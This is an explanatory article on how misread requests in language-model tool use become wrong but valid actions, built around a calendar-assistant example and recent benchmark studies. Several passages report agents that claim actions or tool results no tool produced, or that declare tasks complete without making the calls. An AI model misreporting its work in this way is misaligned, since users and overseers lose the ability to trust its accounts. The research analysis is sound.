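# Garbage in, garbage out in language-model tool use: how a misread request becomes a wrong action

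## How a language model turns a request into a tool call

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text. It can explain how to reschedule a meeting, but it cannot open a calendar by itself. Tool use, also called function calling, lets it act through other software. A developer gives the model a list of operations that the software can carry out, and the model writes a structured request for one of them, known as a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness, which is the software around the model, passes it messages, executes its calls and returns the results. When a harness runs a model in a loop, so that the model makes a call, reads the result and chooses what to do next, developers call the system an agent. Each run leaves a trace,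 which is a record of its messages, calls, results and final answer.

The earliest printed use of "garbage in, garbage out" recorded in Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) is from an Indiana newspaper, *The Hammond Times*, of 10 November 1957. In it, the army programmer William Mellin explained that a computer cannot correct its programmer's mistakes because it cannot think for itself. Who coined the phrase is unknown. George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, believed that he had, but the course in which he remembered doing so took place at least a year after the newspaper article, according to Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?*

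In Mellin's account a person supplies the garbage, but in tool use the system often produces it. Even when a user's request is clear, the model can put the wrong date or customer number in the call, and the tool then runs the call as written.

### From sentence to calendar

On Wednesday 9 December 2026 a user in Edinburgh types "Move my call with Sam to next Friday" to an assistant. The assistant is an agent with three tools: `find_events` searches the user's calendar, `update_event` changes an entry in it, and `send_message` writes to another person. The user knows two Sams, and the calendar holds three calls with them:

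- `evt_201`: budget call with Sam Okafor, Thursday 10 December, 15:00
- `evt_202`: contract call with Sam Okafor, Monday 14 December, 10:00
- `evt_203`: weekly call with Sam Reyes, Thursday 10 December, 11:00

The user means the budget call, and wants it at the same hour on Friday 18 December.

Long before this sentence arrives, a developer has written a schema for each tool, a formal description of which arguments it accepts and of what type. (An argument is one value in a call, such as a date.) In roughly the notation of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the schema for `update_event` looks like this:

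```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Change the start time of a calendar event.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "start"]
  }
}
```

The tool needs two pieces of text, one of them in the standard date and time format. The calendar tool in Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent* has a similar schema, with a few more fields for attendees and recurring meetings.

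The harness now sends the model the user's sentence, the three schemas and, if the developer included it, today's date, all as text. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, in a syntax its models saw in training. The model can use this calendar tool without having seen it before. *3. How can words turn into actions?*, Gruppetta's October 2026 introduction for beginners, explains that the model combines a general skill from training with whatever description the harness supplies, and that either can cause it to fail.

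Next, the system must work out what "Sam", "my call" and "next Friday" refer to, because the tools need an identifier and a date. The result is its intermediate interpretation, or what it takes the request to mean before it acts. Some agents write this out as a plan or summary, but often it shows only in the arguments the model chooses.

The model first writes a call to `find_events` with "Sam" as the search term. Its reply marks this text as a tool request and not as words for the user, which is how the harness tells the two apart. The harness compares the call with the schema, finds nothing wrong and runs the search. The calendar returns the three entries above. The harness adds them to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model, which writes a second call:

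```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "arguments": {
    "event_id": "evt_201",
    "start": "2026-12-18T15:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

Again the harness checks the call and runs it. The calendar changes the entry and returns a short confirmation, such as `{"event_id": "evt_201", "status": "updated"}`. After receiving it, the model calls `send_message` to tell Sam Okafor the new date, receives another confirmation, and writes a sentence telling the user that the scheduled call has moved. In Anthropic's version of the loop, the harness continues until the model's reply ends in something other than a tool request, usually a finished answer.

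### Three ways to misread eight words

That run went well. The same eight words allow at least three others, each with a fault in one argument.

| Misreading | What the model writes | What the calendar does |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong Sam | `"event_id": "evt_203"` | Moves the weekly call with Sam Reyes |
| The wrong call | `"event_id": "evt_202"` | Moves the contract call with Sam Okafor |
| The wrong Friday | `"start": "2026-12-11T15:00:00Z"` | Moves the budget call to 11 December |

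The date is the least obvious source of error, because many people do not notice that "next Friday" has two meanings. Some speakers count from today, so on 9 December they mean the 11th. Others count from the current week, so they call the 11th "this Friday" and the 18th "next Friday". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Schedulers stumble over what ‘next’ week means*, the nearer day is the usual meaning in southern England, and the later one in Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States, but speakers within a region differ too. Common Errors in English Usage's *next, this* (2016) finds no standard pattern and advises people to check. Wohlin's student thesis at Lund University, *See you next Tuesday* (2019), found that readers were most divided when the day was three or four days off and least divided when it was tomorrow, and a Friday two days away falls somewhere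 between.

Three events and two dates make six possible `update_event` calls, only one of which is what the user wanted. All six satisfy the schema, the calendar will execute any of them, and the confirmation has the same form each time.

The next call does more damage. If the model has picked the 11th, it uses `send_message` to tell Sam Okafor that the budget call is on Friday 11 December. Before that, the only error was in the user's own calendar, and the user could fix it in seconds. Now Sam may rearrange a day around the wrong date.

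When a request is ambiguous, an assistant can ask which Friday the user means. But models also get clear questions wrong. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on calendar problems, many of them about clock changes and unusual time zones, and scored the format of each answer separately from its correctness. On 500 questions in everyday language, with the required format spelled out in the prompt, Phi-4 formatted every answer correctly but got only 45.0% right. Gemma-2-9B also formatted every answer correctly and got 30.2% right. GPT-5-nano, the strongest of the seven, got about 73% right. These are small models, most of them now old, and the problems are deliberately hard, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current assistant gets a Friday wrong. But current assistants can make the same kind of error, giving a correctly formatted date that is the wrong day.

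### Malformed calls, wrong-but-valid calls and calls that never happened

A malformed call breaks the schema. For example, the model leaves out `event_id` or puts "next Friday" where the tool requires a date. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of long tool-use tasks, classifies wrong types, missing fields and broken JSON (the notation in the examples above) as "formatting error". Ordinary software catches these errors easily by checking the call against the schema, without knowing anything about Sam. The harness can then return an error message to the model. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a weather request has no location, so the model reads the error and tries again, two or three times if necessary, before it apologizes to the user. Developers can also prevent most malformed calls through constrained decoding, which stops the model from generating any token (a short piece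 of text) that would break the required format.

A malformed call is sometimes the fault of the harness, not the model. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The harness listed the tools' names and descriptions but left out their schemas, so models wrote `duration` where a tool expected `duration_minutes`, or copied the placeholder `param` from the instructions as if it were a real argument name.

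A wrong-but-valid call satisfies the schema but does something the user did not mean. All three misreadings in the table are of this type, which *ToolMATH* labels "wrong parameter value". A schema check cannot catch them, even with stricter typing, because 11 December 2026 is a real date and a Friday, and `evt_203` is a real entry. To reject the call, software would have to compare it with what the user wanted, and the system's only record of that is the user's request in English. The harness uses a language model because ordinary code cannot interpret such requests, and the model has already misread this one. A developer can add rules for some cases, such as refusing to move a meeting into the past, but these rules block only implausible mistakes.

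*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agents, notes that some researchers call such errors functional hallucinations. A functional hallucination is a plausible action that is wrong in meaning, whereas an ordinary hallucination is a false statement. These errors are also silent failures, meaning that no error message appears. *RITE* (2026), a study of e-commerce agents, stresses that a tool's output can also fit its schema and be wrong without raising an exception.

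A correct call can still lead to a wrong action. Many harnesses contain an adapter, code that fills in defaults and rewrites arguments before the tool runs. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examined agents that operate graphical interfaces and found cases where the adapter changed what an argument meant, so a call with a valid form carried out the wrong operation. This would happen to the budget call if an adapter treated the user's 15:00 as New York time. Of the 335 failures in the study, 82 arose at the execution stage, where tools accepted or ran actions without checking that they were valid, correctly filled in or safe at that moment.

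Sometimes an assistant reports an action without having executed a tool call. For example, it tells the user that the budget call is now on 18 December, but the trace contains no `update_event`. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without having executed anything in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. Most of this came from an interaction between model and harness. When a model wrote an action and a final answer together, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the action could execute. This happened in 462 of the 469 traces in which a proprietary model made no call. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of traces under this harness and in 93.5% under its native function-calling interface. The percentages therefore apply to particular pairings of model and harness, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are some generations old.

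Better interfaces have not eliminated the problem. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 evaluation by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, describes mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did, including tasks that agents declared complete without having made the calls. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, which returned a value the model was unlikely to guess. Every model skipped the call in at least 11.8% of cases, and one did so in 28.5%. Skipped calls are not all false reports, since they include answers from memory that never mentioned a tool. Once a model had made the call, it rarely invented further data, and the highest rate was 2.4%.

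Ordinary code can find a missing call, unlike a wrong-but-valid one, because the harness has a record of which calls it executed. The hard part is working out from free text what the assistant has claimed. When Gurram's rule flagged a report as false, it was right about 96% of the time, measured against a model acting as judge, but it missed roughly a third of the cases the judge identified.

### Why the surrounding code needs predictable output

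Anthropic describes tool use as a contract that makes the model "less like a text generator and more like a function you call". The comparison holds for the format of the output but is less reliable for its content, and the software that receives the output relies on both. A person who reads "I've moved it to Friday the 11th" may notice that the date is wrong and say so. The calendar code writes whatever value is in `start` to the calendar. Its developer wrote it in advance for the outputs they could foresee, and it has no branch for the case where the model meant the other Friday.

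Predictability is how far a builder can foresee what a step will produce. It has several parts, and a step can have some without the others. One part is whether the same request gives the same call each time. Prakash (2025), in *Function calling using LLMs*, a guide for software engineers, acknowledges that systems built on language models are not yet fully deterministic. Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice on identical tasks at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice between tokens, and about 15% of the right-or-wrong verdicts differed between the two runs.

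Models can also be sensitive to wording. "Move my call with Sam" and "push Sam back" ought to produce the same arguments, but even smaller changes can affect a model's answers. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, adding a preamble that restated the answer format and the rules of civil time, without changing the questions, raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the computer-generated problems from 17.8% to 26.8% but lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's from 18.4% to 8.4%. A developer who had tested the preamble only on Gemma would have wrongly expected it to help Qwen.

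The last part is visibility, which is whether the code that receives a wrong output can detect the error. It can detect a malformed call but not a valid call with the wrong content, so a system can log no errors while adding incorrect events to a calendar.

Predictable output can still be incorrect. If an assistant always reads "next Friday" as the 11th, it will be wrong for most people in Edinburgh, but one test will reveal the error and the developer can correct it. If it sometimes reads the phrase as the 11th and sometimes as the 18th, it may well pass that test and then send Sam the wrong date the next morning.

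## Theory: how errors multiply, and what later steps can repair

The calendar assistant needed three tool calls to move one meeting. Suppose each call has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. Then all three are right about 86% of the time (0.95^3). In general, if each of n independent steps is right with probability a, all n are right with probability a^n. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 35.8% of the time (0.95^20).

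Better models can complete longer runs, but their errors still accumulate. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that with a 99% success rate per step, a 10-step run succeeds 90.4% of the time and a 100-step run 36.6%. The chance of success drops below half at the 69th step. At 99.9% per step, about one in ten 100-step runs still fails.

The formula holds under three conditions. Errors must be independent, so that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Mistakes must never be repaired. And every step must be necessary, so that one error ruins the result. The last condition is the easiest to relax, by letting n count only the steps on which the result depends. If an assistant needlessly looks up the weather before moving a meeting, for example, the extra call does no harm and shouldn't be counted. Recovery and dependence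 between errors change the arithmetic more.

### What a check can save

Suppose that a step errs with probability p. A check then catches an error with probability d, and the agent retries once, erring again with probability p regardless of what went wrong the first time. The step can end wrong in two ways. Either the check misses the error, with probability p(1 − d), or it catches the error and the retry is wrong as well, with probability d·p². Adding them gives:

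P(step ends wrong) = p(1 − d) + d·p²

With p = 0.05 and 20 steps, the results are as follows. The last column shows what would happen if the retry never failed.

| Share of errors the check catches (d) | Chance that a step ends wrong | Success over 20 steps | Success with a perfect retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 48% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 2.2% | 65% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.7% | 86% | 90% |
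| 1 | 0.3% | 95% | 100% |

When checks detect 30% of errors (d = 0.3), making retries flawless cuts the failure rate by about one percentage point, while raising d to 0.9 cuts it by 38. This is because most of the remaining failures come from undetected errors. The harness's schema check, for example, catches only malformed calls. If these make up 30% of an agent's mistakes, the check has a d of about 0.3, however carefully the developer writes it. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, argues that no mechanism inside a data system can establish that an operation matches what the user needed.

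The formula overstates the benefit of checking in two other ways. It leaves out false alarms, which make an agent redo correct work, and it assumes every detected error can be reversed. For example, the assistant can move the budget call back to the right Friday but cannot unsend the message to Sam.

Agents often notice and fix their mistakes, which is the usual objection to a^n. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 traces of agents working in browsers and desktop applications. They found 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents fixed without outside help, often within a few steps. In 172 of those cases, the agent never visibly recognized the error, but carried on with the task and the problem went away. Recovery from errors was associated with completing the whole task, though probably in part because easy tasks make both more likely. Recovery also varied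 by setting, with agents resolving 66 of 201 errors on one set of Web tasks and 659 of 1,202 on the desktop benchmark.

Repair depends heavily on whether the environment returns an error message. *ASIWorld*, a 2026 benchmark that places agents in a survival game, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but struggled when no signal prompted them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied workflows of more than 60 steps, where most failures came from high-level decisions that triggered no warning. These mistakes spread for a median of 17 steps, and 60.0% surfaced only at the final step. When agents resumed their own failing runs without a hint, GPT 5.5 recovered 21.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 23.7%. Those runs had already gone wrong, so the figures are too low for errors in general. The rate found by Duan and colleagues is probably too high for silent errors.

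Agents can also miss an error when evidence of it is available. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In their opening example, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent changed its own account's name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A check that compared the recipient with the request would have caught this. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents do use such evidence.

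### Mistakes with a common cause

In the recovery formula, a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. That may be roughly true after a missing bracket, but it is doubtful after a misreading, because the model, the request and the instructions are the same as before. If half the retries repeat the mistake, a 20-step task that uses a check with d = 0.9 succeeds 57% of the time, compared with 86% when retries are independent.

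*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they correct it without outside feedback, and can make it worse. The survey cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed only 16.7%. Perhaps the errors a strong model still makes are harder for it to detect.

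Voting runs into the same limit. If three readings of a request are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority is wrong only when at least two of them fail:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three steps read a request independently and each is wrong 10% of the time, a majority is wrong at most 2.8% of the time, since two wrong readings might disagree with each other. If one step reads the request and three later steps all work from its reading, the three agree with one another but are still wrong 10% of the time. Many real cases lie in between. If 5% of requests mislead every reader and the rest of the 10% is chance, a majority of three is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more votes cannot bring the rate below 5%.

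How much voting helps therefore depends on why the readings fail. Patel and colleagues propose voting among models, and they justify assuming that errors are independent by using different random seeds and settings. A new seed can change which reading the model picks, but "next Friday" is ambiguous whatever the seed. Zhang cites a study of 14 decision-making systems whose errors concentrated on the same 141 situations, as shared causes would produce.

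Dependence between successive steps can make a^n too pessimistic. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. If those two rates are treated as a simple chain, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong over a long run, and putting that average into a^n predicts that 37% of 20-step runs contain no error. The chain itself gives 0.97^20, or 54%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. Across the domains studied, 69.5% of runs with a first mistake never recovered to solve the task. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), who measured falling reliability on longer tasks in *Beyond pass@1*, likewise write that "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

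### What a later step cannot get back

A user writes, "Pay every invoice due this week except the Acme invoice." One step of an agent reads the message and writes a note for the next one: "Pay all invoices due this week." The next step receives only the note, so it pays the Acme invoice too.

This user's request and a request to pay every invoice lead to the same note, so the later step has to treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. A more capable model working from the same note has the same problem. If one such request in five excludes Acme, the best policy based on the note is to pay Acme every time, which is wrong in one case in five.

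Information theory has a general result about this, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right action, C the full context (here, the user's message) and M the note written from it. M depends on Y only through C, so the three form a chain, Y – C – M, and

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; X) is mutual information, the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In the example, the uncertainty about whether to pay Acme is 0.72 bits, and the message removes all of it while the note removes none. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to compare single agents with teams. They prove that the lowest error rate achievable from M cannot be lower than the lowest achievable from C. This is because a step that has the message could write the same note itself and then apply any rule that another step would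 apply to the note.

The result applies only to a step that receives nothing but M. Re-grounding means giving a later step the original request along with the previous step's output, so the result no longer applies. The payment step then has both the note and the message, which includes "except the Acme invoice". Evidence from other sources can also help. If the accounting system marks the Acme invoice as disputed, the payment step can find that out without the note.

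Restrictions do get lost in this way. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens when one agent hands a restriction to another. When the agent passed the restriction on directly, it survived in all 120 runs and no agent took a forbidden action. The researchers then rewrote the handoff in ways such as summarizing it or putting a deadline ahead of the restriction. In 600 runs with a single rewriting, the rates at which the restriction lost parts or stopped applying altogether ranged from 14.8% to 43.7%.

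Summaries written from other summaries lose more information. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, written from the previous note and its own round. All six models learned less in the chain. On the ten games where the chain lowered gpt-6.1-sol's score most, it averaged 1.65 points out of 5 in the later rounds, against 4.24 for the single agent.

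Liu then let the writer of each note read the record of every earlier round, while the next player still received only 300 characters. The score rose to 3.47, recovering 70% of the loss, and the same change recovered 82% for gpt-6-astra. Asking the writer to revise the old note, or to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Losses on ordinary requests may be smaller, because Liu's agents had to work out the rules for themselves, while an agent handling a request can copy the user's exception from it.

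Giving every step all the information also has a drawback. Tran and Kiela's proof concerns the best possible reader, and they acknowledge that actual models use long contexts imperfectly. In their experiments on questions that require combining several facts, a single agent sometimes did only slightly better than a chain of agents passing messages. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% accuracy and the chain 37.6%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the chain led by 36.4% to 29.0%. These tests used Gemini 2.5 and open models of similar age.

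*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the choice as a tradeoff. A step can fail more often as its context grows, but it can also fail more often if it starts from a summary instead of the full material. Repeating the user's request adds little context, since the one about the invoices is ten words long. The tradeoff becomes significant when the material to pass on is the full record of a long run.

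Researchers in language processing met this problem long before agents existed. Their systems ran in stages. One program labelled the parts of speech, another used the labels to parse the sentence, and a third used the parse to work out who did what to whom. Each stage usually passed on only its best guess, so an early mistake affected every later stage. In 2006 Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng instead treated the stages as a network of linked probabilities and drew many samples from the possible outputs of each, so that the final stage could choose the answer with the most support across many candidate readings. This improved performance on both tasks they tried, which were identifying the roles in a sentence and judging whether one text implies another.

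The same idea would help the calendar assistant. Its first step could pass on "11 December, 60%; 18 December, 40%" instead of the 11th alone. Suppose a later step finds the user's diary full on the 11th, and people are ten times less likely to move a call to a full day than to a free one. The odds become 0.4 to 0.06 in favor of the 18th, which is now 87% likely. A step that had received only the 11th would detect the clash but have no other date to consider.

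### The half-life dispute

When a^n holds, each additional step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor, so success declines with the number of steps as a radioactive sample decays over time. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents behave roughly like this. He used data from METR, a research organisation that had compared agents' success on 170 tasks with the time people needed for them. METR estimated a time horizon for each agent, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time.

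Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The task length for 80% success should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the length for 50%. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many necessary subtasks and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

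On 4 February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. For every model k was below 1, typically about 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37. This favors the critics of the compounding argument, since an agent that survives the early part of a task would seldom fail later. Ord also warned that the data could not settle how well models perform at high reliability, because METR's original curve fitted about as well as the Weibull but implied a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

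However, the falling hazard may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure in every ten minutes and the other half have a 50% chance. The hazard within each task is constant, but across the whole set 25.5% of runs fail in the first ten minutes, 17.4% of the survivors fail in the next ten, and 11.0% of those left fail in the ten after that, because runs on hard tasks tend to fail first. Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a Weibull fit with k below 1 is compatible with a falling, constant or even rising hazard within each task.

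Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If success depends mainly on the task, two runs of the same task tend to end the same way. If it depends on luck during the run, they often differ. Zhao compared METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. In the older of METR's two data releases, the hazard appeared to rise for all five leading models. In the newer release, it appeared to rise for nine of ten models, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timing people.

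Even the repeated runs give an answer only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b fell by 31.5 percentage points in a similar comparison of 48 steps with 96. For both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

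These are small models working on arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. The results still count against treating a as fixed, because the chance of getting a step right depended on how much else was in the task. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The failure rate for each block of six steps returned to between 1.4% and 4.6%, the level of a short task. Outside an experiment, an agent can restart like this only from a verified intermediate value.

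## Experiments that plant an error or hide the request

When Zhao restarted a chain of arithmetic from a correct intermediate value, the failure rate returned to that of a short task. The opposite experiment puts a wrong value into a run that is going well. A related experiment changes no values but hides the user's request from the later steps. Both compare two versions of the same task, so they can separate the effect of one fault from the difficulty of the task. Traces of ordinary failures can't separate the two, because agents make more mistakes on hard tasks and would often fail those anyway.

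### One wrong argument in the first call

Gurram's experiment is the closest to the calendar assistant's mistake. When asked for the weather in London, for example, the model writes a correct call with "London" as the city. Before the call executes, the harness replaces "London" with "Manchester", which also satisfies the schema. The simulated weather tool returns the weather in Manchester, and the agent carries on from there. In other tasks, the harness swapped in another patient's identifier, a related drug or an event that did not exist, or moved a date by 180 days. Because the swap came after the model had written the call, the agent could not refuse the wrong value and could only notice that the result was odd and call the tool again.

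Each run with a planted error had a matching clean run, in which the same model did the same task with the same prompt and no swap. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, 52.4% of the clean runs ended wrong, against 74.5% of the runs with a planted error, a rise of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Of the 516 pairs in which the clean run was correct, 286 went wrong with the planted error. Another 47 pairs were wrong only in the clean run, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

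The 22-point loss understates the effect of a wrong argument reaching a tool, because in many runs the argument never reached one. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with a planted error, so the harness rarely had a call to corrupt, and about 95% of its answers were wrong in both conditions. GPT-4o-mini often wrote malformed calls, which the tools rejected. The other five models lost between 24.6 points (GPT-4.1-mini) and 36.0 points (GPT-3.5-Turbo).

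In 376 pairs, the run with the planted error executed at least one call and no call failed validation. Across these pairs, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram selected them by what happened after the error was planted, so the increase applies to those runs and is not a clean estimate of the error's effect.

In 157 of the 286 runs that turned wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 152 of these, the model had written the right argument itself, yet it did not react when the result was for the wrong city or patient. In 135 of the 157, the final answer also contained values that the correct tool result did not support. In the other 22, the answer passed and the run failed only because the call was never corrected, so a small part of the effect comes from the strict grading.

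The remaining 129 runs failed in several ways. In 48 the agent left out a necessary call, and in 27 it reported a result or an action that no tool had produced. In 39 it declined to answer, which also counts as wrong in the grading, although a refusal does less harm than a confident answer about the wrong patient.

### Why model judges saw so little

Gurram graded the runs with ordinary code. It checks that the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, and that any changes to stored records were the ones requested. It then checks that each temperature, price or date in the answer matches the correct tool result, which the code can usually recompute because the tools are simulators. Other grading methods gave very different estimates of the damage on the same 1,085 pairs.

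| Grading method | Wrong without planted error | Wrong with planted error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that checks calls, records and values | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 points |
| GPT-4o-mini as a single judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 points |
| Panel of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 points |
| Matching words with a reference text | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 points |

The judges compared each answer with a stored reference, but the references in this benchmark describe the task, with phrases such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" or "Event deleted", and do not contain its answer. A judge given the Mumbai reference and an answer with a temperature cannot tell whether the temperature came from the right call, or from any call. The panel marked about two thirds of the answers wrong whether or not the harness had planted an error. In 118 pairs it marked only the answer with the planted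 error wrong, and in 91 only the answer without it. For DeepSeek-V3, the panel estimated that planting an error lowered the error rate by 6.3 points, while the code measured a rise of 32.6.

Human graders had the same trouble. Three annotators labelled 100 runs using the same references and agreed closely with one another, but they disagreed with the code on 18 of the 85 runs it could grade. Gurram compared those 18 with the correct tool results, which supported the code in 16 cases and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without executing any tool.

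The benchmark's stored list of correct calls also contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks, so the code derived the correct calls from the request instead. Gurram wrote some of the grading rules while looking at the same data, which could favor the method, but varying 20 of the rules one at a time changed average accuracy on clean runs by at most 2.7 points.

The harness limits how far the result generalizes. When Gurram gave the models the parameter schemas the harness had left out, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Better harnesses would let more calls execute, including more with wrong arguments. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, each condition had one run per task, and the harness corrupted only one argument in the first call.

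Gurram has withdrawn some claims from two earlier versions of the paper, including an estimate that a planted error spreads with a probability of about 0.62. The old analysis divided each run into stages, and its scoring code counted a run as reaching the second stage only if a tool had returned an error or the word-matching rule had already marked the answer wrong. Every run that reached the second stage therefore failed by definition. The old analysis also credited Gemini 2.0 Flash with rejecting 95% of the planted errors, although the model had hardly called any tools.

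### Errors that trigger a message and errors that don't

An agent that doesn't repeat a call may have missed the error, or noticed it but been unable to fix it. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests noticing and fixing separately. It gives a model the opening steps of a multi-step tool task, with an error planted in the last of them, and asks for the next step. The model has to recognize the error, name its type and write the corrected call. The table gives scores out of 100 for recognizing the error.

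| Planted error | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real tool that doesn't suit the task | 23 | 10 | 37 |
| A tool that doesn't exist | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| A missing or invented argument name | 80 | 93 | 95 |
| A wrong argument value | 86 | 94 | 97 |

A call to the wrong tool can have valid arguments, so it runs and returns a normal result. The other three errors often make the tool return an error message, which helps the model find the mistake. Most of the wrong values in this benchmark are ones that tools reject, such as values in the wrong format, so the last row doesn't show that models notice wrong dates or wrong customer numbers. The calendar assistant's `evt_203` is more like the first row, because the calendar accepts it.

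Models sometimes fixed errors they had not recognized. GPT-4o scored 59 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56 for correcting the choice of an unsuitable tool, far above their scores for recognizing it. Duan and colleagues also saw agents get past errors without mentioning them. Some weaker models treated correct steps as mistakes, and telling them to look harder for errors could make that worse.

### Faults in what the model reads

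Both experiments plant the error in a call. The error can also be in what the model uses to write the call: the user's request, the tool's documentation or the result of an earlier call. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, altered each of these. They recorded 600 runs for each of four models, applied 15 kinds of change to them, and compared the arguments in the new runs with the originals. One type of failure, which they call task deviation, is close to a wrong-but-valid call. In their example, a user asks for search suggestions for Australia and the agent sets the region to "US".

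The table gives the share of runs with a task deviation after three of the changes.

| Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first detail from the request | 58.2% | 51.3% | 41.7% | 55.2% |
| State a wrong data type in the documentation | 46.0% | 49.0% | 14.2% | 37.8% |
| Restyle the field names in tool results | 19.0% | 20.2% | 6.8% | 0.7% |

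The last row is a rough baseline. Renaming `event_id` to `eventId` should hardly affect what a model does, so the 19% and 20% for the two GPT models probably reflect run-to-run variation more than harm from the new names. Compared with that baseline, removing a detail from the request added about 30 points for GPT-4o-mini and 39 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The tools seldom rejected those calls. With the first detail removed, they still accepted about 98% of the calls by the two GPT models. Xiong and colleagues explain that the models made up a plausible value for the missing argument. Sometimes the models instead recovered the value, either because the remaining text implied it ("Japanese language" implies the code "ja") or because another tool could supply it. The experiment had only one turn of conversation, so a model could not ask the user for the missing detail. The rates would probably be lower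 for an assistant that can ask.

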